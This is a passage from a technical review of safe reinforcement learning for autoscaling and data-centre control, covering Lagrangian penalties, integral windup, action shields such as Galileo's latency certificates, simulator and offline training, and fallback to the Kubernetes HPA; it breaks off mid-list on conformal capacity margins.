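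Results also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. On one task with a limit of 400, the fixed weight averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Spoor and colleagues conclude that a method can meet the limit on average and still violate it in individual runs, and they raise the possibility of training to a stricter limit than the real one. An operator deploys a single controller, so the average over ten seeds is of little use unless the operator also tests that controller.

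### Limits that no policy can meet

If no policy can meet the limit, v − d stays positive and λ grows without bound. Suppose the cloud provider runs short of machines and the invented service cannot get more than 4 replicas for 100 blocks. λ rises by 0.5 per block, from 2 to 52, although the controller cannot respond. When capacity returns, the controller runs 6 replicas for about 300 blocks and then 5 for about 400 more before λ is back in its usual range. Control engineers call this problem integral windup.

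*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each state its own multiplier. Where no safe policy exists, the multiplier tends to infinity and the learner ignores the reward. Ramirez and colleagues see some use in this, since a multiplier that never stops growing often means the limit can't be met.

One precaution is to cap λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which updates λ after training has ended, first tests fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000. It sets the cap at the highest value at which the agent still keeps more than 75% of the reward it earns with no penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks, so a designer has to find the cap separately for each system. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running sum with a weighted average that gives older violations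 progressively less weight. This prevents windup but loses the main benefit of integral control, because a small persistent violation no longer keeps raising λ.

A limit that no policy can meet does more harm when several classes of work share capacity. Golla and colleagues rebuilt a published task scheduler that raises a class's penalty whenever it misses more than 5% of its recent tasks. In their smallest system, no policy can get the miss rates for both critical and analytics tasks down to 5%, so both penalties kept rising. The analytics penalty grew more in relative terms, from 2 to between 4.9 and 24.1 depending on the version.

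By the end of training, the adaptive penalty for a missed critical task was only 1.5 to 2 times the penalty for a missed analytics task, although the operator considered the former 5 times as bad. The operator's cost ended 38% to 58% above the optimum, compared with 11% for the same learner with fixed penalties.

### Rare violations and changed traffic

When the limit is strict, step 1 has very few violations to count, so much of the movement in λ is due to chance. If a block lasts an hour, or 240 steps, the invented service has no violations in 89% of hours with 5 replicas and in 24% of hours with 4. A single violation in an hour puts the measured rate at 0.42%, four times the limit, and raises λ by 0.32, while an hour with none lowers it by 0.1.

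Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within about 10% takes around 100 violations, or 17 days of live traffic. A simulator can generate that much data quickly. Smoothing the estimates also helps, but it adds to the lag. Stooke and colleagues smooth their proportional and derivative terms.

The controller may also exceed the limit for much of its training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) explains that the policy learned with the current λ can be unsafe even though the update is heading towards a safe one. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports this in a controller that has to follow electricity demand within temperature limits. Early in training, it tracked demand closely but broke the limits, and it began to stay within them only as the multipliers grew.

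Starting with a high λ can avoid this early phase. From λ = 10, the invented service would run 5 replicas for its first 164 blocks before trying 4. A real learner could still cause violations while exploring, because it has to discover how well 5 replicas perform.

A controller that meets the violation limit in training may still exceed it in service. If the example service's traffic turns bursty in the way described earlier, the ten-to-one rotation has a violation rate of 0.59%, nearly six times the limit. A multiplier that keeps updating in service would rise in response. Starting from λ = 2, it would pass the new switching point after four blocks at 5 replicas, and the controller would then run mostly 6. This works only if the policy learned in training how to respond to a higher λ under bursty traffic.

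### Orange's core network

An early infrastructure test comes from the French telecommunications company Orange. In *Safe RL for Core Network autoscaling*, Long and Fraysse (2024) trained controllers that add or remove virtual machines in a mobile core network, the part of a mobile network that registers phones and sets up their sessions. In their simulator, which allows up to 100 machines, a machine becomes more likely to crash when new users connect too quickly. The constrained controllers had to keep a safety cost below 2 in each batch of 640 steps. A crash added 10 to this cost, and a dangerously high connection rate added as much as 10 per step.

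After 48,000 training steps, plain PPO had caused the most crashes and dropped the most calls. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer of both and used fewer machines, about 45 on average. The PID version had the fewest crashes and dropped calls, with almost none after the first 7,000 steps, but it used about 60 machines.

The comparison with plain PPO does not isolate the effect of the multiplier, because plain PPO's reward penalised crashes and dropped calls but not high connection rates. Only the constrained controllers had a training signal that came before a crash. PPO with a fixed penalty on the same safety cost would have been a fairer baseline. Long and Fraysse also report no repeated runs.

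PPO-Lagrangian then ran on a testbed with real core-network software and up to five machines. The experiment lasted 134 hours and covered 3,000 steps, with 6 crashes. The controller averaged 2.9 machines and a dropped-session score of 0.001, compared with 3.1 machines and 0.07 for DQN, an unconstrained learner. If the testbed used the simulator's batch size, λ changed only about four times during the experiment, so adjusting the penalty probably contributed little to the good result.

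### SLA-MORL's adaptive weights

Some systems adjust their weights without a Lagrange multiplier. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) describes a controller that assigns GPUs and CPU cores to machine-learning training jobs. The starting weights depend on whether the user prioritizes time, cost or a balance of the two. For a cost-priority job, they are 0.1 for time, 0.6 for cost and 0.3 for efficient use of the hardware. When the job violates one of its targets, the controller adds up to 0.5 to that target's weight, depending on the violation's severity, and then rescales all three weights to add up to 1.

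Unlike a multiplier, these weights don't accumulate past violations, and they return to their starting values when the violation ends. They are also capped. If a cost-priority job misses its deadline as badly as the scale allows, the time weight becomes 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4, the same as the cost weight, and stays there however long the violation lasts. A separate penalty for violations adds some pressure, but nothing in the formula keeps increasing the penalty until the job meets its target.

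Mostafa and colleagues tested the system on 13 training workloads on a real cluster. With time priority, it met its targets in 61.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% for static allocation. The figures were 77.1% and 33.8% with cost priority, and 82.1% and 39.2% with balanced priority. The paper's headline result is a 73.4% improvement in compliance, but that figure appears to be the average compliance level, because the same column gives 19.2 for the unoptimised baseline.

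In the most relevant test, which kept the weights fixed instead of adapting them, compliance fell by 31% on average and by 42% for time-priority jobs. Adapting the weights therefore seems to help, at least compared with keeping them at these starting values, which Mostafa and colleagues do not say they tuned. Even with adaptation, more than a third of time-priority jobs missed their targets.

### The PPO-Lagrangian agent of Golla and colleagues

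Golla and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the small task-placement systems whose exact optimum they had computed. Their PPO-Lagrangian agent had a limit on the miss rate of every class except the least critical. They set each limit to the optimal policy's miss rate for that class, so all the limits were achievable. They started the multipliers at the operator's weights and chose the step size that gave the lowest exact cost in trial runs.

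In the smallest system, the agent's final cost was 10% above the optimum, compared with 11% and 9% for PPO with the two fixed per-class rewards. The agent missed 2.6% of critical tasks against a limit of 2.1%, and only one seed in ten met the limit. In the largest system, its final cost was 68% above the optimum, and no seed met both limits. The agent did not differ significantly in either system from PPO with the operator's weights as fixed penalties.

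This is partly because the multiplier moved too slowly. In the smallest system, the critical penalty rose from 10 to 13.7 over about 98 updates. In the second half of training, the agent still missed 2.9% of critical tasks, 0.8 percentage points over the limit. With η = 1, that excess added only 0.008 to the penalty per update. At that rate, raising the penalty by another 10 would take 1,250 updates, nearly thirteen times as many as in the whole training run.

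Adjusting the multiplier also had little room to improve results, because correcting for the success bonus is worth only 1% in this system. The bonus initially made a missed critical task count 3.7 times as much as a missed analytics task, instead of the operator's 5. By the end of training, the updates had raised the ratio to 4.9 without using any information about the bonus.

The null result therefore shows that adjusting the penalty adds little when the designer already knows roughly how large it should be, and that it does not make up for a learner that falls well short of the optimum. The result is weaker evidence about the situation Lagrangian methods are meant for, in which the operator knows the limit on violations but not the penalty needed to meet it. A test of that situation would start the multipliers at zero or an arbitrary value and compare the agent with fixed penalties chosen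 with equally little information.

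## Shields that check each action before it runs

A shield checks each action separately before it takes effect. It uses a model of the system to predict whether the action could lead to a violation and, if so, substitutes a safe one. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, limits the average violation rate over many steps, so it can still let through a single action that removes half the replicas just before a burst.

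### The model, the property and the substitute

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve to minimise heating energy. The safety property requires that the 100-litre tank never overflows or runs dry, and that the valve stays in each position for at least three seconds. The model gives only ranges for the flow. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open.

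The algorithm that builds the shield treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any flow within those ranges. It starts from the forbidden states and works backwards, marking every state from which the opponent can force a violation whatever the controller does. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For the tank, it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so a tank holding 94 litres could reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close.

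An autoscaler is similarly committed to its decisions, because a replica ordered now may take 90 seconds to start serving requests. If traffic can grow by at most 10 requests per second in each 15-second step, it can grow by 60 requests per second before the new replica is ready. A shield would therefore block the removal of any replica that left less than 60 requests per second of spare capacity.

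The shield can act before or after the controller chooses. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions, such as "hold", "add one" and "add two", and the controller picks from it. A post-shield lets the controller choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that common algorithms such as PPO have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield works with any controller, even one that has finished training, but it can disrupt training if the learning algorithm credits the reward to the proposed action instead of the one that ran.

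### What the proofs assume

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available and that the system never violates the property. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. Neither proof depends on how well the controller has learned.

Both proofs depend on the model, which must include everything the real system can do. When the algorithm builds the shield, it counts any run in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the controller. The theorem therefore stays true if traffic jumps by 100 requests per second in one step, but it guarantees nothing in that case. Könighofer and colleagues likewise say that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model.

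Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This holds only if the shield's corrections stay the same over time, which rules out a shield whose model is updated from live data.

### Shields and error budgets

The water-tank shield rules out every possible violation. The same approach would block every replica count in the invented service, since even 6 replicas have a 0.004% chance of a violation in each step. If violations are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1% over an hour and 21% over a day.

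Probabilistic shields allow an action if the probability of a violation over a limited number of steps does not exceed a threshold, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the controller keeps taking risks instead, the total risk can exceed the threshold. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the controller could still act safely afterwards, but a controller that takes it all four times fails with a probability of 34%.

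*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any permitted violation probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

Their example translates to a service whose days are equally likely to be calm or busy. On either kind of day, the controller can save money with an action that is certain to cause a violation, and the limit on the probability of a violation is 50%. A policy that takes this action on only one kind of day meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both does not. On a calm day, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on a busy one. If the shield allows the action on both kinds of day, it permits the policy that exceeds the limit, but if it blocks the action on either kind, it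 interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk taken and intervenes when it passes the limit. It never blocks an acceptable policy but can let an unacceptable one through. A pessimistic shield enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. They also build shields from logs of past decisions, adding permitted choices one by one as long as the limit holds. These shields are safe, relative to the model, and less restrictive, but they can need many logged decisions.

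In practice, even simple probabilistic shields prevent most violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that must cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. Agents shielded with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 had few violations during training. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but had violations throughout.

### Projection to the nearest allowed action

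When actions are continuous, such as CPU shares or cooling set-points, a safety layer can replace an unsafe action with the nearest allowed one. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) does this with a linear model of how the action affects the safety measure, so each correction takes only a few arithmetic operations.

A linear model fits latency poorly near full load. If a queue receives 400 requests per second and can serve 500, with p99 = 4.6 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate), then p99 is 46 ms, and at that point each request per second of lost capacity adds 0.46 ms. A layer that extended this slope linearly would predict that p99 stays under 100 ms until capacity falls to 383. p99 actually passes 100 ms at 446, and below 400 the queue grows without limit.

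Projection also leaves the system exactly on the boundary of the allowed set, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes, so any error in the model can cause a violation unless the boundary includes a margin. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared projection with replacing unsafe actions and with removing them from the list of choices. It recommends against projection, which intervened more often than replacement and was complex to implement.

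### A margin for one queue

In the same queue, a 100 ms limit on p99 latency requires 4.6 ÷ 0.1 = 46 requests per second of spare capacity. A load of 400 requests per second therefore needs a service rate of 446, which leaves almost no room for error.

Suppose the operator wants to meet the limit even if load rises by 20% and the servers slow down by 20%, perhaps because of other programs on the same machines. The load becomes 480 requests per second, so the slowed servers must be able to handle 526. Their normal capacity must then be 526 ÷ 0.8, or about 658, which is 48% more than before. Tolerating 5% changes instead of 20% would require a capacity of 491.

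A shield could apply this test to each proposed action. If the controller proposed cutting capacity from 700 to 600, p99 would rise only from 15 to 23 ms under current conditions. Under the 20% changes, however, capacity would fall to 480 and load would rise to 480, so the queue would never clear. The shield would reject the cut and raise the proposed capacity to 658, the lowest value that passes the test.

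At a capacity of 658 requests per second, the servers are 61% busy, so an HPA with a target of about 61% would choose the same capacity at this load. At other loads the capacities differ, because the required capacity is 1.5 times the load plus 57.5. The servers should therefore be 34% busy at a load of 40 requests per second but 66% busy at 4,000. A fixed utilisation target leaves too little margin for a small service or too much for a large one.

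This calculation treats the service as a single queue with random arrivals and assumes that conditions have settled, so it ignores any existing backlog and the time new capacity takes to start.

### Galileo's latency certificates

Saxena and colleagues built Galileo, a shield of this kind for applications made up of many services. They start from the Autothrottle episode described earlier, in which the autoscaler took six minutes to correct for a shift in load on a hotel-reservation benchmark with a latency limit of 100 ms. TopFull, a learned admission controller, had a similar delay on the same application. It started limiting requests three minutes after traffic rose, and p99 latency rose to as much as 20 times the limit.

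Both controllers reacted to latency that had already risen. Galileo instead estimates an upper bound on p99 latency if every service were to receive up to δ (delta) more load and run up to δ slower. Saxena and colleagues call this bound a performance robustness certificate. In the one-queue example, δ was 20%.

A real request passes through several services, so its latency is the sum of several waits. Saxena and colleagues approximate the distribution of that sum with a Gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters. Measuring the load and speed of every service would add too much overhead, so Galileo estimates the parameters from the latency of whole requests:

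1. It fits the curve to the latencies of the past 60 seconds.
2. It changes the CPU allocations or request limits slightly, waits 20 seconds, and fits the curve again. It does this ten times, changing several services at once, and works out how strongly each service affects the two parameters.
3. It extends these effects in a straight line to the worst case, with every service slowed by δ and every load raised by δ.
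4. It reads p99 from the resulting curve.

A full cycle of small changes takes about 210 seconds, during which the controller uses the effects measured in the previous cycle. That is almost as long as the four minutes Autothrottle took to detect the new load. Galileo can still react sooner, because it refits the latency curve separately and more often.

To check a proposed action, the shield adds its expected effect to the worst case and recomputes p99. For example, a 10% cut in a service's CPU counts as a 10% drop in its speed. If the predicted p99 is above the limit, Galileo looks for a safe action by changing the proposal in small steps, adding CPU or lowering the request limit, until the predicted p99 is within the limit. This works because more CPU and less traffic generally reduce latency.

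### A reward that charges for risk

Galileo also changes the reward used in training:

reward = original reward − w × sigmoid(certificate − limit) − penalty if the shield intervened

The sigmoid is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the certificate is at the limit. The paper's general formula adds this term, but the term is a penalty in its listing of the two controllers. For Autothrottle, the original part of the reward penalizes CPU use while latency is within the limit and penalizes latency otherwise. Saxena and colleagues tuned the weight w for this controller and chose 16.

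The intervention penalty applies only when the shield rejects an action, which may be rare. The sigmoid term applies at every step and rises before latency reaches the limit. Like the dangerous connection rate in Orange's experiment, it gives the controller an early signal, so the controller can learn to avoid risky conditions without first causing many violations. It is still a fixed penalty whose weight the designer has to choose.

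### Fewer violations, at a price

Saxena and colleagues tested Galileo with δ = 20% on the hotel application and a social network, using five one-hour traffic recordings. The ranges below cover the different request types.

| Autoscaler compared with Autothrottle | Hotel reservation | Social network |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in violations, with shield | 98.4–99.4% | 49–76% |
| Reduction in violations, without shield | 93–99% | 28–60% |
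| Extra CPU cores, with shield | up to 22% | up to 16% |

On the hotel application, the average violation rate fell to 0.05%. For example, in one recording the certificates rose after three and a half minutes, and Galileo added CPU before latency became a problem. The version without a shield added less CPU, and the shield would have replaced that increase with a larger one. Autothrottle did not respond until minute 10, after several violations.

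Most of the improvement remains without the shield, so it comes from the changed reward. How much of it depends on certificates is less clear. Saxena and colleagues also trained a version of Autothrottle with the same extra term, but with measured p99 in place of the certificate. The main text reports 96–99% fewer violations for Galileo than for this version, but the appendix reports only 28% fewer on the hotel application, with 1.6% more CPU. If the appendix is right, much of the gain comes from penalising high latency more heavily, which needs no model. They also did not test Autothrottle with the extra cores that Galileo used, so some of the gain may come from running more capacity.

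Gains were weaker when a background job competed for the CPU, and the paper again gives two sets of figures. The main text reports 75–98% fewer violations on the hotel application and 5–33% fewer on the social network, while the appendix reports 62–75% fewer and 41–65% fewer.

The drawback was much larger for admission control. Galileo's version of TopFull reduced violations by 0–6% on the hotel application and 1–60% on the social network, but it also lowered average goodput, the rate of requests the controller let through, by 40% and 35%, respectively. Peak goodput fell by only 10% and 6%.

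The violation rate excludes requests that the controller rejected. On the hotel application, Galileo's stricter limit let through 40% fewer requests than TopFull, so Galileo could serve more users on time only if TopFull were late on more than 40% of its requests. An objective that counts rejected requests as failures would therefore probably favour TopFull there.

### How often the certificates held

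Saxena and colleagues describe certificates as provable bounds on latency. They tested the bounds by running the two applications for more than 250 hours and comparing each certificate with the highest p99 they observed when loads and CPU use were within δ of the original.

| Size of change (δ) | Share of environments in which the certificate was high enough |
|---|---|
| 5% | 93–97% |
| 10% | 78–93% |
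| 20% | 75–93% |

At the 20% setting used for the controllers, the bound was too low in 7% to 25% of environments, depending on the type of request. The true share may be higher, because the test could only include conditions that happened to occur. Saxena and colleagues also removed periods when traffic changed drastically, which is when an operator most needs a bound.

One cause is the straight-line extension in step 3. In the one-queue example at a capacity of 658, it predicts a p99 of 32 ms under the 20% changes, while the queueing formula gives 99 ms. A shield using it would accept a capacity of about 518, at which those changes overload the service. With 5% changes, the extension predicts 21 ms and the formula gives 22 ms. Another cause is the fitted curve, whose p99 on the hotel application averaged 11–17% below the measured value.

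Certificates can also be far too high. For one request type on the social network, certificates computed with δ = 20% averaged 9.7 times the worst latency observed within 10% changes, yet still failed to cover almost a tenth of environments. A controller that keeps such a certificate under 100 ms may have to hold actual latency near 10 ms, which wastes capacity.

A certificate that is too low does not always cause a violation, since actual latency may still be within the limit. The hotel application could therefore have a violation rate of 0.05% even though its certificates failed much more often. The bounds are estimates with a measured failure rate, not guarantees, and the 0.05% is an experimental result that may not hold for other traffic. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds weaken when the queueing assumptions fail, when conditions change during sampling or when the changes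 are large. They exclude crashed services.

### When no action is safe

A shield can only choose among the available actions. If the one-queue service cannot grow beyond 600 requests per second, no capacity setting tolerates the 20% changes. Galileo's search raises CPU until the certificate is within the limit, but Saxena and colleagues give no rule for stopping when the cluster has no CPU left.

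Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirement if no shield can meet it. At a capacity of 600 requests per second, the example service can still tolerate changes of about 15%. If the system reaches an unsafe state while running, the shield can take a preset action, such as landing a drone, or allow only the safest remaining action. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows only the safest action whenever no action meets its risk threshold. An operator could also hand control to a trusted simpler controller, but that controller would have the same capacity.

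A shield has more options if it can also reduce demand. To tolerate the 20% changes with a capacity of 600, the example service would have to limit its normal load to about 361 requests per second, rejecting nearly 10% of its traffic. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) reduces demand by raising prices instead. Its shield for a GPU cloud blocks actions that would let a backlog grow faster than the cloud could clear it. During a simulated burst, the shield raised the price until demand was manageable, and the backlog stayed bounded. Without the shield, the controller did not recover. Average return was 339 with the shield and 31 without it.

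None of these measures removes a queue that has already formed. If a new replica takes 90 seconds to start, every action available to the autoscaler in that time may lead to violations, and a shield can at most shorten those violations.

### Controllers that rely on the shield

A controller trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the controller earns the normal reward when the shield corrects an unsafe proposal, its best policy can include unsafe proposals. Penalising those proposals helps but does not guarantee that they disappear. With or without the penalty, the shield has to stay on after training.

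In the extreme case, an autoscaler could propose removing replicas at every step and let the shield stop it at the minimum safe capacity. In the one-queue example, capacity would then always be 1.5 times the load plus 57.5. This might work well, but the shield's formula alone would determine capacity, and any error in the model would affect the service directly.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* measured agents' reliance on shields in a two-player version of the game Snake. An agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games when it played without one. Three agents trained with shields, also playing without one, won between 698 and 776, even though two of them had received a penalty for every blocked action during training. With a shield switched on during play, all four agents won between 906 and 925.

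*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports results more favourable to training with a shield. Averaged over six navigation tasks, agents that never had a shield caused 1,023 violations after training. Agents that lost their shield suddenly, partway through training, caused 502, and agents whose shield was applied with a steadily falling probability caused 5. Rewards in these tasks were rare, and unshielded agents often failed to learn the tasks, which may explain why shielded training helped here and hurt in Snake. Only the agents that kept their shield had no violations, and they had an accurate model of which actions were dangerous.

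## Protecting the service while a controller learns

A shield needs a model of which actions are dangerous, and an operator may not have one when training starts. The controller then has to cause some violations to learn how heavily they are penalized. A correct reward does not prevent these violations, because the controller receives the penalty only after users have waited.

Suppose a learner tries 3, 4, 5 and 6 replicas on the invented service for one day each. It causes about 230 violations on the day with 3 replicas, 35 on the day with 4, and 3 on the other two days combined. The four-day total of about 268 exceeds the budget of 173 for a whole month. A higher λ would make the learner abandon 3 replicas sooner, but only after violations had occurred there. Even a controller that usually runs 5 replicas and spends only 5% of its time experimenting with 3 has a violation rate of about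 0.25%, two and a half times the budget.

In *AWARE*, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured service-level violations during learning on a real cluster. They trained FIRM's agent, which sets replica counts, CPU limits and memory limits, on 16 kinds of workload. They then ran the same workloads under two rule-based autoscalers, the HPA and the Vertical Pod Autoscaler (VPA), which sets each replica's CPU and memory from its past use. The rule-based autoscalers caused five violations per 100 episodes, where an episode is 100 decisions.

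| Training episodes | Agent's violations, as a multiple of the rules' | Agent's CPU utilisation, relative to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 | 32% lower |
| 101–200 | 22.2 | 43% lower |
| 201–300 | 12.7 | 22% lower |
| 301–400 | 10.1 | 10% lower |

The agent took around 400 episodes to overtake the rules. It caused about 505 violations in that time, while the rules would have caused 20 if their rate had stayed constant. The agent also left more CPU idle in every period, so the violations did not save money. An untrained agent runs too little capacity at some moments and too much at others.

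### Training in a simulator

The most cautious approach is to keep the controller off the live system until training is over. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) does this for a data centre cooled with outside air, because trial and error could overheat servers until they shut down. Its agent trains on prediction models fitted to recorded data and only then controls the real cooling.

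A controller can violate service levels in a simulator without harming anyone, and it can train on conditions that have not yet occurred in the real system. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a physics model of a building that takes weather, server load and control settings as inputs. Meta uses the model to train its cooling controller on scenarios missing from its records, so it can install the controller in new buildings that have no records.

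The simulator has to be accurate for the policy that the learner ends up with. Suppose a simulator of the invented service ignores other programs on the same machines and is too optimistic by one replica. It gives a violation probability of 0.05% at 4 replicas, but the real figure is 0.6%. With λ = 10, a suitable weight for the real service, the learner settles on 4 replicas and appears to use half its violation budget. On the real service, it uses six times the budget. Longer training in the same simulator would not reveal the error. Training can even lead the learner toward such errors, because they can make a policy score better in simulation than it would on the real service.

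Startup delays are easy to simulate incorrectly. If simulated replicas start working immediately, the learner gains nothing by adding them before a burst. On Huang's cluster, its policy would perform much like the reactive autoscaler that missed its target in 60 of 61 seconds.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that simulators of server rooms are so inaccurate that policies trained in them are hardly deployable. That seems too strong, because Meta put a simulator-trained policy in direct control of a data-centre region's airflow in 2021. But Meta's controller sets only the airflow, and its simulations start from recorded conditions, so its simulator has to predict less than one for a whole cooling plant.

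### Training on logged data

Offline reinforcement learning trains only on records from an existing controller, which contain real delays and traffic, so training causes no new violations. However, the records cover only what the old controller did. The HPA calculates its replica count from its measurements, so similar conditions nearly always lead to similar counts. If the invented service has run only 5 or 6 replicas for a year, its log contains no evidence of how it would perform with 4.

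The learner still has to estimate how untried actions would perform. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. As Zhan and colleagues explain, the errors then build up, since each estimate of future reward relies on others. The usual protection is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, but this can make it too cautious. A policy confined to 5 and 6 replicas could not drop to 4 at night, when 4 were enough.

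A model can also learn to make predictions without using the actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes work by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The team had less than a year of records, collected under a fixed set of rules that left many settings unchanged throughout. A model trained on these records predicted well, but its predictions often depended only on the sensor readings, and a controller cannot use such a model to choose settings.

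Prediction error did not reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One test changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by a plausible amount. The team also preferred to train on data from periods when the learned controller was running the plant, because that controller had used a wider range of settings. The plant produced only about 300 such records a day.

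Collecting varied data requires experiments on the live system. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a cooling controller by Lazic and colleagues that learned a simple model of a server floor by making random changes within safe limits. On the invented service, a learner could try 5, 6 and 7 replicas without exceeding the budget. It would learn nothing about 4 replicas, so the operator has to choose between safer experiments and more informative ones.

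### Starting from the existing autoscaler

AWARE combines logged data with live training, in a procedure that Qiu and colleagues call bootstrapping:

1. The HPA and VPA run the service, and AWARE records every state, action and reward.
2. The agent trains on these records. A second model steers it towards actions that appear in them.
3. When the average reward reaches a threshold, the agent takes over and continues to learn on the live service.
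4. When its reward is high and steady enough, learning stops.
5. If the reward later falls or becomes erratic, learning resumes. The operator can give control back to the HPA and VPA in the meantime.

In 100 paired tests on synthetic applications, bootstrapping reduced violations before convergence by a factor of 16.9 and raised CPU utilisation by 47.5%, compared with the same agent without it. In the earlier measurement, the agent without bootstrapping averaged about 25 times as many violations as the rules over its first 400 episodes. The same reduction there would leave about 1.5 times as many as the rules, so users may still have had somewhat worse service during training. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different applications and training lengths.

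The test in step 3 may let an agent take over without having shown that it matches the rules. Qiu and colleagues describe the test as a check that the agent has caught up with the rules, and they set the threshold to 130, roughly the rules' average reward per episode. But the HPA and VPA choose every action during bootstrapping, so the recorded rewards appear to reflect the rules' performance rather than the agent's. This would explain why the agent never took over when the threshold was higher.

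The risk from training can also recur when a controller moves to a new application. When Qiu and colleagues moved a trained FIRM agent to a different application, its reward dropped by 46% on average, and it needed about 230 episodes of retraining. AWARE shortens retraining with a second network that summarises how each workload has behaved and passes the summary to the agent. The agent then adapted 5.5 times faster than with FIRM's method. Qiu and colleagues warn that a workload unlike any in the training set still requires ordinary training.

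### Learning within the HPA's formula

An operator can also limit early damage by letting the learner adjust only one number in a rule that already works. Mayerhofer (2023), in a diploma thesis on explainable autoscaling, extends Q-Threshold, an earlier system in which an agent adjusts the scaling threshold that operators normally keep fixed. According to Mayerhofer, the resulting autoscaler limits the worst case and performs acceptably from the start.

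This can work because the HPA's formula limits how far the agent can move the replica count. If 4 replicas run at 90% CPU and the agent may choose any target between 50% and 90%, the formula gives between 4 and 8 replicas. DDPG cut the service to one replica in RLScale-Bench, but even an untrained agent could not do that here, and the count still follows the traffic.

The protection depends on the permitted range of targets. With the HPA's 10% tolerance, a target of 90% allows utilisation to reach 99%, where the single server from the first section would have a p99 of 4.6 seconds. If the highest permitted target is 70%, utilisation can reach only 77%, which gives a p99 of about 200 ms. The agent also inherits the formula's weaknesses, such as adding capacity only after load has risen.

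Mayerhofer, Morichetta and colleagues (2025), in *HPAQT*, report a tenth as many violations as Q-Threshold and better results than the standard HPA. Total violations stayed below 0.5% over more than 12 hours. That is promising for a lightweight learner, but 0.5% is five times what a 99.9% objective allows, and half a day includes few of the traffic patterns that occur in a year. Like HPAQT, Shaikh and colleagues' agent selects an HPA target, but it also chooses replica counts, so the HPA formula alone does not limit its mistakes.

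### Deciding when to fall back

If a learned controller performs badly in service, the operator can switch to a fallback controller, which is simpler and already trusted. For a learned autoscaler, the obvious fallback is the HPA. The operator also needs a rule for when to switch.

AWARE uses the reward to decide when to retrain, so any fault in the reward also affects that decision. On the invented service with λ = 1, going from 5 replicas to 4 raises the reward but multiplies violations by twelve. A trigger based on reward would count this as an improvement. AWARE also checks only at the end of an episode, so a bad policy can make up to 100 decisions before the check.

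The operator could count violations instead, for example by switching whenever an hour contains three or more. If violations are independent, a policy running 5 replicas would trigger the switch about twice a year, and one running 3 would almost certainly trigger it within the first hour. A policy running 4 would trigger it after about six hours on average, by which time the service would have had about eight violations, a small part of the monthly budget of 173. Real violations come in bursts, though, so a single bad five minutes could also cause a switch.

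### Capacity margins from past forecast errors

A controller can also check in advance whether it has enough evidence to act. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) test this in *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning* with a controller that forecasts CPU and memory demand every hour and adds a margin to each forecast, aiming to provide enough of both resources in at least 95% of hours. The controller does not use reinforcement learning, but the same check could govern a learned forecaster.

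The controller first divides the permitted 5% risk of a shortage between CPU and memory. An even split gives each 2.5%, but if spare memory is expensive, the controller can accept more memory shortages and fewer CPU shortages. It then sets each margin by split conformal prediction, which ranks past forecast errors. With 192 hours of records and a risk of 2.5%, the margin is the 189th smallest error, with only three larger. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it exceeds the margin with a probability of 4/193, or 2.1%.

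Stricter targets require longer records. A risk of 2.5% requires at least 39 hours of records, while a 99.9% target divided evenly between two resources would require 1,999 hours, or almost twelve weeks.

Before it uses a split, the controller checks that:

- the record is long enough for the required ranking;
- it is still long enough after a correction for errors that resemble those of neighbouring hours;
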